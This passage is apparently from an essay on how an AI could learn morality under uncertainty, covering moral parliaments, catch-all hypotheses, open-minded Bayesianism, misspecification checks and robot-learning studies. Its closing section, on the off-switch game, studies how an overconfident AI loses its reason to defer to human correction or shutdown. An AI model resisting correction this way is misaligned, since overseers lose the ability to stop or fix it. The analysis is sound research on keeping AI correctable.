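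Variance voting has a stranger defect. Suppose the agent can only divert a trolley from five people towards one, which the utilitarian values at −1 instead of −5, or do nothing, which the deontologist values at 0 instead of −1. For this single decision, the utilitarian side wins with any credence above 0.5. Ecoffet and Lehman then add a button that causes a disaster, with a value of −300 for the utilitarian and −10 for the deontologist. Neither would ever press it. But the button greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian's values, so the difference between one victim and five now counts for little after the division, and the utilitarian side needs a credence of about 0.89. (Ecoffet and Lehman average the spread over all the situations the agent meets, which changes these thresholds but not the defect.)

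Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that some defect of this kind is unavoidable, because no deterministic voting system that lets more than one theory affect the result can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options. Takeshita and colleagues also divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation before combining them. They report that the combined output agrees to some extent with common-sense morality.

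Hedging protects an agent against the extreme demands of whichever theory is ahead. It prevents an agent that slightly favours utilitarianism from pushing a man in front of a trolley when a less objectionable option is almost as good. However, Ecoffet and Lehman hold the credences fixed. If Bayes' rule sets each theory's number of seats in the parliament, the protection disappears as evidence accumulates. After 100 typical cases in the running example, Constraints would have no seats in a parliament of a thousand.

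The designer could allocate the seats by stacking weights, which don't drift. In the dam example, the best fixed mix is about 89 per cent P and 11 per cent Q. This mix still predicts that 54 per cent of people would call it permissible to keep the cracked dam in use. But if the AI used these weights in place of credences, the expected choiceworthiness of keeping the dam in use would be about −99. The AI would then have the dam repaired however much evidence it had heard, and the repair would save the town.

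It would do so only because dams came up often enough. If one case in 2,000 concerned a dam instead of one in 100, the best weight for Q would be about 0.6 per cent. The expected choiceworthiness of keeping the dam in use would then be about +4, so the AI would leave it unrepaired. The weights depend on how often Q improves the prediction, regardless of what is at stake. A designer who wants lasting protection against rare disasters has to reserve some weight for that purpose on moral rather than statistical grounds.

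No distribution of seats would give the right answer about the man at the window. Outcomes ranks watching slightly above not watching, because of the pleasure it gives, and Constraints ranks the two equally. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences, so it would rank watching higher too. This property is attractive for settling disputes between theories, but it is a drawback when all of them are wrong.

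### Could a mix be the true theory?

Whether a mix can replace the missing theory depends partly on whether morality has one basic principle or several. Monists think it has one, while pluralists think that several considerations matter in their own right and that no single principle explains them all. W. D. Ross, who gave the classic statement of pluralism in 1930, held that we have separate duties, such as to keep promises, to repair the wrongs we have done, to help others and not to harm them. He thought that when these duties conflict, we must judge which is weightier in the circumstances.

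For a pluralist, a hybrid theory could be true. Helping a drowning swimmer and respecting the owner of the boat both matter, and the first matters more. A person who takes both into account holds one theory, according to which Outcomes and Constraints each leave something out. She is not hedging between two theories that might each be right. Likewise, diverting the trolley towards two people could be the right act, and not merely a safe one, if the number of victims and how they are harmed both matter.

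This defence does not extend to every kind of mix. A fixed mix of Outcomes and Constraints gives a probability of 0.525 that breaking the promise is permissible, but it contains no reason for or against breaking it. MacAskill and colleagues allow the entries on a list to be single considerations as well as complete theories, for example whether killing is equivalent to letting die. Even then, a credence of 0.65 that killing is worse differs from the view that killing is somewhat worse. The credence can rise to 1 as evidence comes in, while the view is a moral claim that could be true or false. Voting systems are also poor candidates for the truth, because it is hard to believe that the right way to steer a trolley depends on a nearby button that nobody would press.

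Ross might not have accepted the simple hybrid either, since he thought no general formula determines how to weigh the duties against each other. If he was right, a and b change from case to case, and the AI again needs weights that vary with the circumstances.

A monist sees all four mixes as ways of coping with ignorance. Ecoffet and Lehman note that giving theories credences suggests that only one of them may turn out to be true. If utilitarianism is true, the agent should have pushed the man, and if the deontological theory is true, it should have done nothing. So if one of the two is true, an agent that diverts the trolley has certainly failed to do the best act. A monist can still recommend diverting the trolley, just as people buy insurance they expect to lose money on, but she won't call this compromise a discovery about morality.

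She can also explain why the hybrid fits so well. Perhaps a single principle that nobody has listed implies both that we may borrow a boat to save a life and that we may not break a promise for a trivial gain. A principle about which rules people could reasonably accept might imply both. The hybrid would then match the principle in the cases used to fit it, but would not explain why those verdicts are right. Derek Parfit attempted a reconciliation of this kind in *On What Matters* (2011), arguing that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule-based consequentialism agree. Many philosophers dispute his argument.

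The hybrid and the monist's principle make the same predictions about the boat and the promise, so those cases can't decide between them. The pluralist seems right that a designer should put hybrids on the list, since they could be true and ordinary updating can test them. But adding hybrids brings in the missing theory only if the listed theories already include the true considerations. A pluralist who never thought of privacy would find nothing wrong with the man at the window, even after giving benefits, property and promises exactly the right weights.

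## Leaving room for theories nobody has formulated

Neither Outcomes nor Constraints contains a principle of privacy, and no way of combining them supplies one. A designer who suspects such gaps can reserve some credence for a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. If the AI starts with 40 per cent credence in each theory and 20 per cent in the catch-all, it is no longer certain that either Outcomes or Constraints is true.

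The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended a catch-all hypothesis in 1970 so that scientists could use Bayes' rule and still keep an open mind. He advised against giving it a definite prior, as Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) recount in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. Bayes' rule also requires a likelihood for the catch-all, which is a further difficulty.

### What "something else" predicts

If neither theory is true, the probability that people will call taking the boat permissible depends on which unlisted theory is true, and the catch-all doesn't favour any of them. Several statisticians argued about this problem in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard*. Leonard Savage said that anyone can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else". George Barnard asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and said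 we don't know it. Savage had already conceded that such probabilities tend to be vague, which he called "an unpleasant reality", but he thought that "something else" was usually very improbable.

Inventing a likelihood for the catch-all doesn't help. If the designer represents ignorance by having the catch-all give every answer a probability of 0.5, it becomes the ordinary hypothesis that people answer at random. Its average divergence is 0.298, worse than the 0.214 for Outcomes, so after 100 typical cases the AI's credence in it falls from 20 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. The AI is then nearly certain that one of its two theories is true, although both are false.

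Dennis Lindley saw no need for the missing numbers because he read a posterior as conditional, giving the probabilities of the suggested hypotheses on the assumption that there is nothing new. If somebody later thinks of a new hypothesis, he held, statisticians can add it. Barnard objected that probabilities based on different lists of hypotheses are not comparable. Lindley replied that a probability of a third means the same thing on any list, and that he would bet at 2 to 1 accordingly. Barnard answered that this was reasonable only if the condition was known to be true, and I. J. Good suggested making the bet conditional.

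A conditional bet is void if its condition turns out to be false. An AI that has to act usually can't make such a bet, because its actions have consequences even if no theory on its list is true. For example, if it leaves a cracked dam in use because theory P permits this, the dam could still fail and cause a flood that can't be undone.

In ethics, the catch-all also doesn't give any act a choiceworthiness. Suppose the AI has 90 per cent credence in Outcomes and 10 per cent in the catch-all, and is advising the man who wants to watch his neighbour through her window. Outcomes gives watching a choiceworthiness of +1, for the pleasure it gives him. If not watching counts as 0 on every theory, the expected choiceworthiness of watching is 0.9 + 0.1 × x, where x is its choiceworthiness if Outcomes is false. The AI should advise against watching if x is below −9, but the catch-all doesn't determine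 x.

Lindley's reading leaves the catch-all out of the sum, and the AI then recommends watching. It also recommends watching if the designer sets x to 0, which assumes that the unlisted theories are, on average, neutral about watching. Reserving credence for unknown theories therefore doesn't make the AI more careful unless the designer also guesses what those theories might forbid.

### Carving a new theory out of the catch-all

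Wenmackers and Romeijn accept the conditional reading and work out how a learner should add a new theory, a method they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their framework, a hypothesis is a set of probability assignments to the possible evidence. Constraints, with its noise model, is a set with one member, because it gives each answer one probability. The catch-all is the set of all assignments that no listed theory produces. The learner doesn't divide its credence among the members of this set, so the catch-all has no definite likelihood.

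Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant. She assumes each dish has a 1 per cent chance of containing Salmonella if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five dishes test positive. If she began with equal credences, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But even a careless kitchen would produce this result only about once in 3,000 visits. She therefore considers a hypothesis she had ignored, that her test strips are contaminated and always turn positive. Given the same prior as the other two, this hypothesis is 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen.

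The same method works for moral theories. The AI gives the catch-all a prior of τ, an unspecified number between 0 and 1. Outcomes and Constraints each get half of the remainder, (1 − τ) ÷ 2. After 100 cases in the expected proportions, Outcomes is 118,000 times as probable as Constraints. The AI can calculate this ratio without knowing τ, because τ affects both posteriors equally and cancels out.

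A philosopher then publishes a theory called Necessity, which says that one may take property or break a promise only to prevent serious harm. It gives "permissible" a probability of 0.9 in rescue cases and 0.2 in promise-breaking cases, which are the true figures, and we can suppose that the theory itself is true. The AI takes a prior for Necessity out of the catch-all, as if the theory had been on the list from the beginning. Let this be 1 per cent of the total prior of the listed theories. The shares of the two old theories fall from 50 to 49.5 per cent each, so the ratio between them stays the same. The AI then calculates

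odds of the new theory over an old one = (share of the new × likelihood of the new) ÷ (share of the old × likelihood of the old),

with the likelihoods covering all 100 cases. Necessity makes the 100 answers about 1.9 billion times as likely as Outcomes does. Its smaller share reduces the odds to about 38 million to 1.

| Theory | Original share of prior | Credence after 100 cases | Share with Necessity on the list | Credence after the same 100 cases |
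|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 50% | 99.999% | 49.5% | About 1 in 38 million |
| Constraints | 50% | About 1 in 118,000 | 49.5% | About 1 in 4.5 trillion |
| Necessity | – | – | 1% | Nearly 100% |

All these credences are conditional on one of the listed theories being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn consider the objection that a learner should at some point state its unconditional beliefs. They reply that making room for new theories requires leaving part of the probability assignment unspecified. That seems right for a scientist comparing hypotheses, but the AI still has no unconditional credence to use in the choice about the window.

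Keeping the old ratios isn't always right either. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who have studied how people should revise their beliefs when they become aware of new possibilities, deny that rationality requires it in general. A new possibility can change how well the old theories explain the evidence. For instance, it might occur to the AI that some people object to taking the boat because it looks too leaky to reach the swimmer. A theft that couldn't save the swimmer would be wrong under Outcomes too, so the designer might raise the probability of an objection under Outcomes from 0.1 to 0.3. Each objection then favours Constraints by 2 to 1 instead of 6 to 1, and the AI has to recalculate the ratio between the two theories, even though both were already on its list.

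The evidence itself may need a new description. The food inspector first recorded five infected dishes. Once she suspects her test strips are faulty, she can say only that five dishes appeared infected.

### When new theories never stop arriving

Necessity overtook Outcomes immediately because the AI gave it credit for cases that people had judged before anyone formulated the theory. A theory written to fit those cases would get even more credit. For example, a theory called Hindsight could have a separate clause for each of the 100 answers and so give each one a probability of 1. Necessity gives the whole sequence a probability of only about 7 in 10^18, because people err unpredictably. Even if Hindsight's prior probability were a million billion times smaller than Necessity's, its posterior probability would be more than 100 times larger.

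A single theory of this kind does no lasting harm, because it also has to predict the next cases and will soon fail. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked what happens if such theories keep coming. Once somebody has formulated the true hypothesis, an open-minded learner's probability for the next observation approaches the true probability if the supply of new hypotheses eventually stops, but otherwise it may not.

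In their first counterexample, a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and there is no limit on how much credence the learner can give a new hypothesis. Before every toss, the learner could then add a hypothesis that predicts tails with certainty and give it 20 per cent credence. The learner's probability of tails would be at least 20 per cent each time, although the true probability is 10 per cent.

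Sterkenburg and de Heide show that open-minded Bayesianism can fail even when the total prior available to newcomers is limited, as it is in the version Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer if τ is a definite number. In Sterkenburg and de Heide's second counterexample, the coin is fair and the true hypothesis is on the list. If the catch-all starts with a quarter of the prior and each newcomer takes half of its remaining share, the ninth newcomer has a prior of only 1 in 2,048. But it gives all the past tosses a probability of 1, while a hypothesis that treats the coin as fair loses half its likelihood with every toss. If there have been 12 tosses since the eighth newcomer, and all the earlier hypotheses treated those tosses as fair, the ninth enters with more than two thirds of the credence. If it predicts heads with a probability of 0.9, the learner's own probability of heads jumps from 0.5 to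 at least 0.77. The tenth newcomer can cause the same jump after 13 more tosses, and so on forever.

This is surprising because the true hypothesis never loses its prior, and by a standard theorem, a Bayesian who gives the truth any prior credence at all converges on it. But the theorem applies to a learner that has all its hypotheses from the start and uses them in every prediction. In the counterexample, each new hypothesis is added after the learner has made its earlier predictions, and is then given credit for fitting those tosses. The philosopher John Earman had worried that late theories would start with too little probability to compete, but Sterkenburg and de Heide think the greater danger is that late theories keep getting too much.

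Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is for the learner to treat a new theory as if it had predicted past observations exactly as well as the learner did. The theory's initial credence then equals its share of the prior, and it can gain credence only by predicting later observations better than the learner does. With this rule and a limited reserve of prior probability, they prove that the learner's probabilities for the next observation converge on the true ones after somebody formulates the true hypothesis, however many false ones are added. They expect the same to hold for predictions about the more distant future, but have no proof.

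Under the repaired scheme, Necessity enters with a credence of 1 per cent and catches up with Outcomes after about 22 more typical cases. Each halving of that initial credence would delay this by only about three cases. Hindsight can enter too, but its clauses about the first 100 people no longer raise its credence.

The drawback is that old evidence doesn't count in favour of a new theory even when the theory's author never saw that evidence. If the AI had found Necessity in a book written before the AI asked its first question, the 100 cases would have been a fair test. Losing them hardly matters when 22 new judgments are enough, but it matters more when informative cases are rare. A true theory that differed from theory P only about cracked dams would need about 660 cases to catch up from a probability of 1 per cent, because only one case in 100 concerns a dam.

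The guarantee also depends on somebody formulating the true hypothesis. Neither method explains where new theories come from or how the AI would notice that it needs one.

### A hypothesis space with almost everything in it

A designer could start with a hypothesis space so large that very little is missing, instead of waiting for new theories. Statisticians call a model nonparametric if no fixed, finite set of numbers can describe all its hypotheses. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (Basak, Roy and Bhattacharya, 2026) builds a nonparametric model from regression trees, which sort cases into groups and make a prediction for each group. The model averages the predictions of several trees and learns from the data how many different trees to use.

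Basak and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to the true curve if that curve is continuous, even if no hypothesis in the space matches it exactly. Just as a staircase with small enough steps can be as close as anyone likes to a smooth ramp without matching it, some hypotheses can be as close as anyone likes to the truth. Their prior gives some credence to hypotheses within any chosen KL divergence of the truth, however small.

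A prior that gives weight to theories arbitrarily close to the true one would solve one of the main problems with giving a moral learner a short list of theories. The AI would not settle on the closest false theory, as it did with Outcomes, because there would always be a closer one, so its predictions would keep improving.

The improvement may be slow. Basak and colleagues guarantee that the error shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of observations, so halving it could take 16 times as much data. Four times as much is typically enough to halve the error if a designer already knows the right formula and the AI has to learn only a few numbers in it. Continuity is also a strong assumption to make about moral judgments. Laws and moral rules often contain thresholds, such as an age of consent, and people's judgments may change abruptly at those thresholds.

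Designers usually get a large hypothesis space by training a neural network, as Agrawal and his co-authors did with the Moral Machine decisions. A big enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, although training may not find the best approximation.

Computer scientists have defined a still larger space, which contains every possible program. Demski and Garrabrant describe the Solomonoff prior as the result of feeding coin flips to a machine that can run any program. Each extra bit halves a program's prior, so a program 1,000 bits long has a prior of 2^−1000. By the log-loss guarantee for posterior averaging, an AI with this prior would never fall more than 693 behind a 1,000-bit program in total log-loss, however many judgments it heard. An AI that stuck with Outcomes would take more than 3,200 cases to fall that far behind the truth, so the guarantee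 is of little use to an AI that has heard only a few hundred judgments. No computer could calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, either.

### Why better predictions may not lead to better actions

Realizability is the assumption that the prior gives nonzero probability to the true process behind the data. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without it, a learner can have bounded prediction losses and still be badly wrong about what causes what, or about hidden variables, which it never observes directly. For an AI that learns from people's answers, whether an act is right is a hidden variable. In the surgeon case, a program that treats the killing as wrong and one that treats it as right can predict the same answers but recommend opposite acts. Most programs that predict the answers would not represent whether an act is right.

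Even if one grants realizability, the proofs that AIXI, which uses the Solomonoff prior, acts well are of limited help. AIXI gets the highest expected reward if its environment is drawn at random from that prior, but Demski and Garrabrant regard this as almost true by definition. A version of AIXI that chooses its actions partly at random provably does as well as possible in the long run, in any environment that a program with a source of random numbers could generate. But people living below the cracked dam could be harmed while the agent was still experimenting.

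Demski and Garrabrant are more concerned that agents like AIXI have to be much larger than the world they learn about. A real AI is part of the world, so it can't contain an exact model of the whole world, including itself. This limits moral learning too, because even if the true moral theory fits on a page, an exact model of how people reach their moral judgments would have to include human minds, upbringing and culture.

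A larger hypothesis space cannot correct biased teachers either, and it can increase their influence. An AI whose prior reaches arbitrarily near the true distribution of people's answers will learn to reproduce almost exactly any bias they share. An AI limited to a short list of strictly impartial theories could not have learned the reluctance to save criminals in the Moral Machine data, however many people expressed it. Those theories would have predicted the choices about criminals badly, which might at least have alerted the designer that the theories and the teachers disagreed. A flexible network predicts the same choices well, so the designer would see nothing wrong with its fit.

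### How much depends on a millionth of the prior

Reserving a little credence for other theories can change which theory the AI eventually believes. Suppose two designers choose the same prior, except that one of them moves a millionth of the credence to Necessity. The priors then differ by one in a million in total variation, the usual measure, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any theory or group of theories. Yet after enough judgments, the AI with the altered prior becomes almost certain of Necessity, while the other becomes almost certain of Outcomes.

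*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) uses a construction of this kind to show that arbitrarily small changes in the prior can alter where the posterior ends up. *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2014) traces the instability to the ability to learn the truth. If a learner can recover the truth from a tiny prior, its conclusions must depend on whether the truth has that tiny prior or none. The effect disappears if one measures changes to the prior by KL divergence, because giving Necessity a millionth of the credence when it had none before is then an infinitely large change.

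Owhadi and colleagues found a stranger instability. When data can take any value in a range, two people can use almost identical models, see the same data and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose an AI is learning how wrong people think a lie is, from ratings on a slider between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses cover every possible average rating, and the first rating is 0.5. Under the original model, the AI estimates the average at 0.5. Suppose the designer then makes a rating within a tiny interval around 0.5 a billion times less probable under every hypothesis except those with an average very close to 1. Each hypothesis is almost the same as before, because the interval is so small. But the rating fell inside it, so the AI rejects the changed hypotheses and concludes that the average is close to 1.

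No designer would deliberately build such a model, and building it would require knowing the rating in advance. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in this kind of sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, and that their examples show general directions in which updating is unstable. Their reply is somewhat convincing for models with thousands of adjustable numbers, since nobody can check every small feature of them. But it doesn't show that ordinary design errors are likely to be harmful in this way.

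A designer cannot remove the instability without also limiting what the AI can learn. If every hypothesis gives the same probability to the data, small changes in the prior have only small effects, but the AI learns nothing. Owhadi and colleagues calculate how the risk grows as the hypotheses become easier to tell apart. In their example, restated for the slider, the AI estimates the share of ratings that are at least 0.75, and the designer specifies only that the average rating is expected to be 0.375. Before the AI sees any data, priors that meet this condition give estimates of at most 0.5. If the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observed ratings can differ from a reference value by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, the AI's estimate after seeing them can be as high as 0.8. With a factor of 10, it can be as high as 0.99.

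They suggest that simpler, coarser models may be safer when information is limited, and report that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. A designer can therefore avoid the problem with the slider by asking people only whether an act is permissible. But even with yes/no answers, whether the AI ever comes to believe Necessity still depends on whether the designer gave the theory a millionth of the prior or none, and a designer who has never thought of the theory can't make that choice deliberately.

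## How a learner can notice that all its theories fail

A designer who can't list every moral theory would at least like a warning when all the listed ones are bad, but the AI's credences don't provide one. The division in Bayes' rule makes the posteriors add up to 1 however badly the theories predicted the evidence. If every theory had given the evidence a probability a million times smaller, the posteriors would be the same, because they only measure how plausible each theory is relative to the others.

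The case of the man who secretly watches his neighbour through her window is extreme. Outcomes and Constraints both give the answer "permissible" a probability of 0.9, but only 10 per cent of people give that answer. Because the two theories assign the same probabilities, each answer multiplies the odds between them by 1, and the AI's credences would stay the same even after a thousand answers, nine hundred of them condemning the man.

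### Checking a theory against the evidence alone

The remedy is to ask how surprising the judgments would be if the best theory on the list were true. Suppose the AI has heard ten judgments about the window, and only one is "permissible". Outcomes predicts nine. If Outcomes and its noise model were correct, the chance of hearing "permissible" at most once would be

10 × 0.9 × 0.1^9 + 0.1^10,

or about 1 in 110 million. The figure for Constraints is the same, so ten answers are enough to show that something is wrong with both.

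The check also works when one theory is far more probable than the other. After 100 typical cases of rescue and promise-breaking, the odds favour Outcomes by 118,000 to 1. Outcomes predicts that people will excuse 28 of the 40 broken promises, but they excuse only 8. If Outcomes were true, the chance of 8 or fewer excuses would be about 1 in 11 billion.

The result of the check depends on what the AI counts. A hypothesis might give "permissible" a probability of 0.62 in every case. It would then predict 62 such answers in 100, which is the number the AI received, even though the hypothesis is badly wrong about both rescues and promises. Someone has to sort the cases into kinds before the check can find this error.

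Even a small error can produce a lot of surprise if there is enough data. If a theory predicts 89 per cent approval and the true figure is 90, a million judgments will be overwhelming evidence against the theory. The AI therefore also needs to know how large the misfit is, perhaps by comparing its theories with a flexible model, as Agrawal and his co-authors did when they used a neural network to find missing principles.

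A failed check doesn't show whether the theory, the noise model or the teachers are at fault. If killing the patient in the surgeon case were right, and most people condemned it because of a shared bias, the utilitarian theory would fail the check even though it was true.

### Robots that notice when they don't understand

Engineers have tested this idea most thoroughly on robots that learn what people want. Such a robot usually assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct and infers which one. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that lets the robot also estimate whether any of its hypotheses is correct.

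Their robot arm carries a cup, and its hypotheses are weights on features such as the cup's height above the table. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to lower the cup. A standard learner concludes that she wants the cup nearer the table.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general method. The robot estimates β, the rationality parameter of the softmax rule, together with the weights, whereas most designers fix β in advance. If some set of weights explains what the person did, the robot finds a high β for those weights. If none does, her action looks random under all of them, and every β is low. At a β of 0, all the hypotheses give her action the same probability, so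 the robot's credences don't change.

The full calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it. For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues therefore compare the push with the weakest push that would have changed the known features in the same way:

estimated β = k ÷ (2λ × (strength of the actual push² − strength of the weakest push²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is the weight of effort in the model. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup sinks a little, she has wasted effort for that purpose, so β is low and she probably wanted something else. The robot converts β into a probability that it has a feature for what she was correcting, and scales its learning accordingly:

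new weight = old weight − step size × that probability × change in the feature.

The sign is negative because the weights represent costs. The researchers calibrated the probability using pushes from 12 people they had told what to correct.

Twelve people also guided the robot arm, holding a cup of coffee, from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's hypotheses were 19 combinations of weights on three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

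| Instruction to participants | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β for the right weights in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop in some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Often unclear from one demonstration, but right from all 12 together |

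In the third result, the robot confidently misread the purpose of some people who were protecting their clothes, because their path from the new starting position also happened to avoid the laptop. Others took a path that did not avoid the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β.

In the final study, another 12 people corrected the robot as it worked. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot had no feature for the problem. Every participant tried both the new method and a standard one without knowing how either worked.

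When the robot lacked the feature, the new method brought its path significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good). When the robot had the feature, the methods performed about the same (p = 0.9991). Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find it significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or at understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46). This is to be expected, because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't supply the missing feature.

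Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied robots that are wrong about which options a person considered. If the person picks an option the robot thought impossible, the robot can tell that its model is wrong, and they recommend that it switch to a safe default. The robot can't detect other errors this way. A shopper might buy expensive peanuts because she never noticed the cheap packet, and the robot would conclude that she likes paying more. In the worst cases they found, the robot came to believe the opposite of what it should. A moral learner could make the same mistake about someone who excuses breaking a promise to a friend because she didn't think of asking the friend's permission.

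### From pushes to moral judgments

An AI could estimate β for moral theories too. Suppose it multiplies the log odds of "permissible" under each theory by β. A β of 1 leaves the theory's predictions unchanged, and a β of 0 gives both answers a probability of 1/2 in every case. The table shows the β that best fits people's answers in each kind of case.

| Kind of case | Best β under Outcomes | Best β under Constraints |
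|---|---|---|
| Taking the boat | 1 | 0 |
| Breaking the promise | 0 | 1 |
| Watching through the window | 0 | 0 |

Only the window cases have a β of 0 under both theories, and the AI should take this as a sign that both theories fail there. A single β for all cases would be less informative. With the original mix of rescues and promises, Outcomes fits best with a β of about 0.6, which looks like an ordinary amount of human error. Bobu and colleagues consider it their method's biggest limitation that a robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise, especially if it has so many hypotheses that one of them can explain almost any single action. The robot then needs a lot of varied human input to discover that no hypothesis explains all of it.

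Part of the method doesn't carry over to moral evidence. A push has a strength and a direction, so even one push can look inefficient. Answering "wrong" takes no more effort than answering "permissible", so the AI needs several answers to detect a pattern. Asking people for their reasons might help. If someone explains that the neighbour never agreed to be watched, that one answer could be enough to show that the AI has no principle about consent to being observed.

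Calibration is also harder. The researchers could tell participants what to correct, but nobody can tell people to answer according to the true moral theory. A designer could instead remove a known theory from the list and see whether the AI notices the gap. That would test whether it can notice that a theory we already have is missing, which may be easier than noticing the absence of one we don't have.

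The greatest difference is that people can be wrong about morality, whereas a person who wants the cup lower is right about what she wants. A low β could therefore mean that the AI's theories are missing something or that people are confused about this kind of case. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also can't tell a bad list of hypotheses from a bad noise model.

What the AI does after the warning therefore matters. One of their suggestions is that a robot helping someone at close quarters should dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on with its task. That seems sensible when the task involves a cup, but it would be dangerous for an AI that has decided to leave a cracked dam in use and doesn't understand why people object. Their other suggestion, that the robot stop and ask when β is low for every hypothesis, suits moral learning better.

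### Updating more slowly

Instead of looking for a warning, a designer could make the AI slower to become certain by raising every likelihood to a power below 1. If the AI considers only Outcomes and Constraints, this delays its certainty in Outcomes but doesn't prevent it. This gives people more time to spot the mistake, but it doesn't make the AI more likely to correct it.

Slower updating can change the result when the hypothesis space is large. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a simulation in which the right curve was a flat line. About half the data points varied around the line, and the rest all lay at a single point on it. The learner considered polynomials of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere.

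The flat line was the closest hypothesis by KL divergence, but in the experiments, ordinary updating led the learner to favour ever more complicated models as the data grew. Raising the likelihood to a power of about 0.4 let the learner predict well from 100 data points. The theorems that establish convergence to the closest hypothesis in large spaces need conditions that can fail even in a problem this simple.

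As in Grünwald and de Heide's test of stacking, the problem is that an average of bad curves can have a good log-loss, which Bayes' rule rewards. Grünwald and van Ommen use SafeBayes to choose the power. It tries several powers and, for each, predicts every data point from the earlier ones. It scores each prediction by the average of the hypotheses' separate log-losses, weighted by credence, so bad curves can't get a good score by being combined. It then picks the power with the lowest total.

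SafeBayes tends to choose a power well below 1 only when the hypotheses with high credence keep disagreeing, so it is loosely another check on the model. A moral learner with hundreds of adjustable principles might need it. Cases on which everyone agrees, such as torture for fun, could correspond to the points that lie exactly on the line. But with only Outcomes and Constraints, SafeBayes would usually give no warning. If the learner divides its credence, its score falls between the two theories' separate losses, so it normally gets the best score by quickly becoming certain of Outcomes.

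### Moving only part of the way

Bervoets and colleagues study a different way of holding back. The learner calculates the ordinary Bayesian posterior and then moves only part of the way towards it:

new credence = (1 − γ) × old credence + γ × Bayesian posterior.

Suppose the AI has equal credences and hears someone condemn the broken promise. Bayes' rule would reduce its credence in Outcomes from 0.5 to 0.27. With γ at 0.1, the credence falls only to 0.48.

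If γ shrinks at a suitable rate, such as 1 divided by the number of judgments, the learner's predictions converge on those of the best fixed mix. In the running example, the credences approach 65 per cent for Outcomes and 35 per cent for Constraints, the same weights that stacking gives. The posterior of McLatchie and colleagues has the same limit, but this rule doesn't require the AI to revisit old data.

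The two kinds of caution have different effects because a power below 1 shrinks each change in the log odds, while the conservative rule shrinks each change in the credence itself. The changes in log odds favour Outcomes on average at every level of credence, but the changes in credence don't always. When the credence in Outcomes is 0.90, another supporting answer can't raise it much but an opposing one can reduce it a lot, so the average credence after one ordinary update is 0.875. The conservative rule's small steps therefore lower the credence on average until it is near 0.65, where gains and losses balance.

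If γ stays constant, the credences never settle, but if γ is also small, they stay near the best mix most of the time. If the true theory is on the list with the right noise model, the conservative learner still becomes certain of it.

Better predictions don't always bring the learner closer to the moral truth. Suppose two thirds of people judge an act correctly, but the AI's noise model assumes that only one in ten does. A Bayesian learner becomes certain of the wrong verdict, while a conservative learner ends up with a credence of 7/24 (about 0.29) in the right verdict. If the noise model instead assumes that nine in ten judge correctly, the Bayesian becomes certain of the right verdict, while the conservative learner's credence in it only reaches about 0.71. Conservative updating helps exactly when Bayes' rule would have led to the wrong verdict, and the designer doesn't know in advance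 whether it would.

Bervoets and colleagues suggest using this behaviour as a test. If the theories make different predictions and the credences don't approach certainty in one of them, the list is misspecified. They don't specify how far from certainty the credences must remain, or after how many observations, for a learner to conclude this. The test would expose the gap in the running example, but it only detects errors that a mix of the theories would reduce. If Reliance were on the list, the AI would become certain of it even though it is false. In the window cases, where the two theories agree, the credences wouldn't change.

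### Why a certain learner stops deferring

The danger is greatest when people try to correct the AI. Some hope that moral uncertainty will make it accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot has a reason to wait if it is unsure whether acting is good and the human's decision carries information about that. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this result weakens if the robot is overconfident or the human is irrational.

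The cracked dam example shows how the incentive disappears. The AI has two theories, P and Q. Keeping the dam in use is worth +10 under P and −1,000 under Q, and repairing it is worth 0. After about 181 typical cases, the AI has a credence of 0.995 in P and plans to keep the dam in use. Then it hears an objection from someone it believes is right nine times in ten. The objection divides the odds of P by 9, which lowers the expected choiceworthiness of keeping the dam in use from about +5 to −34, so the AI drops its plan.

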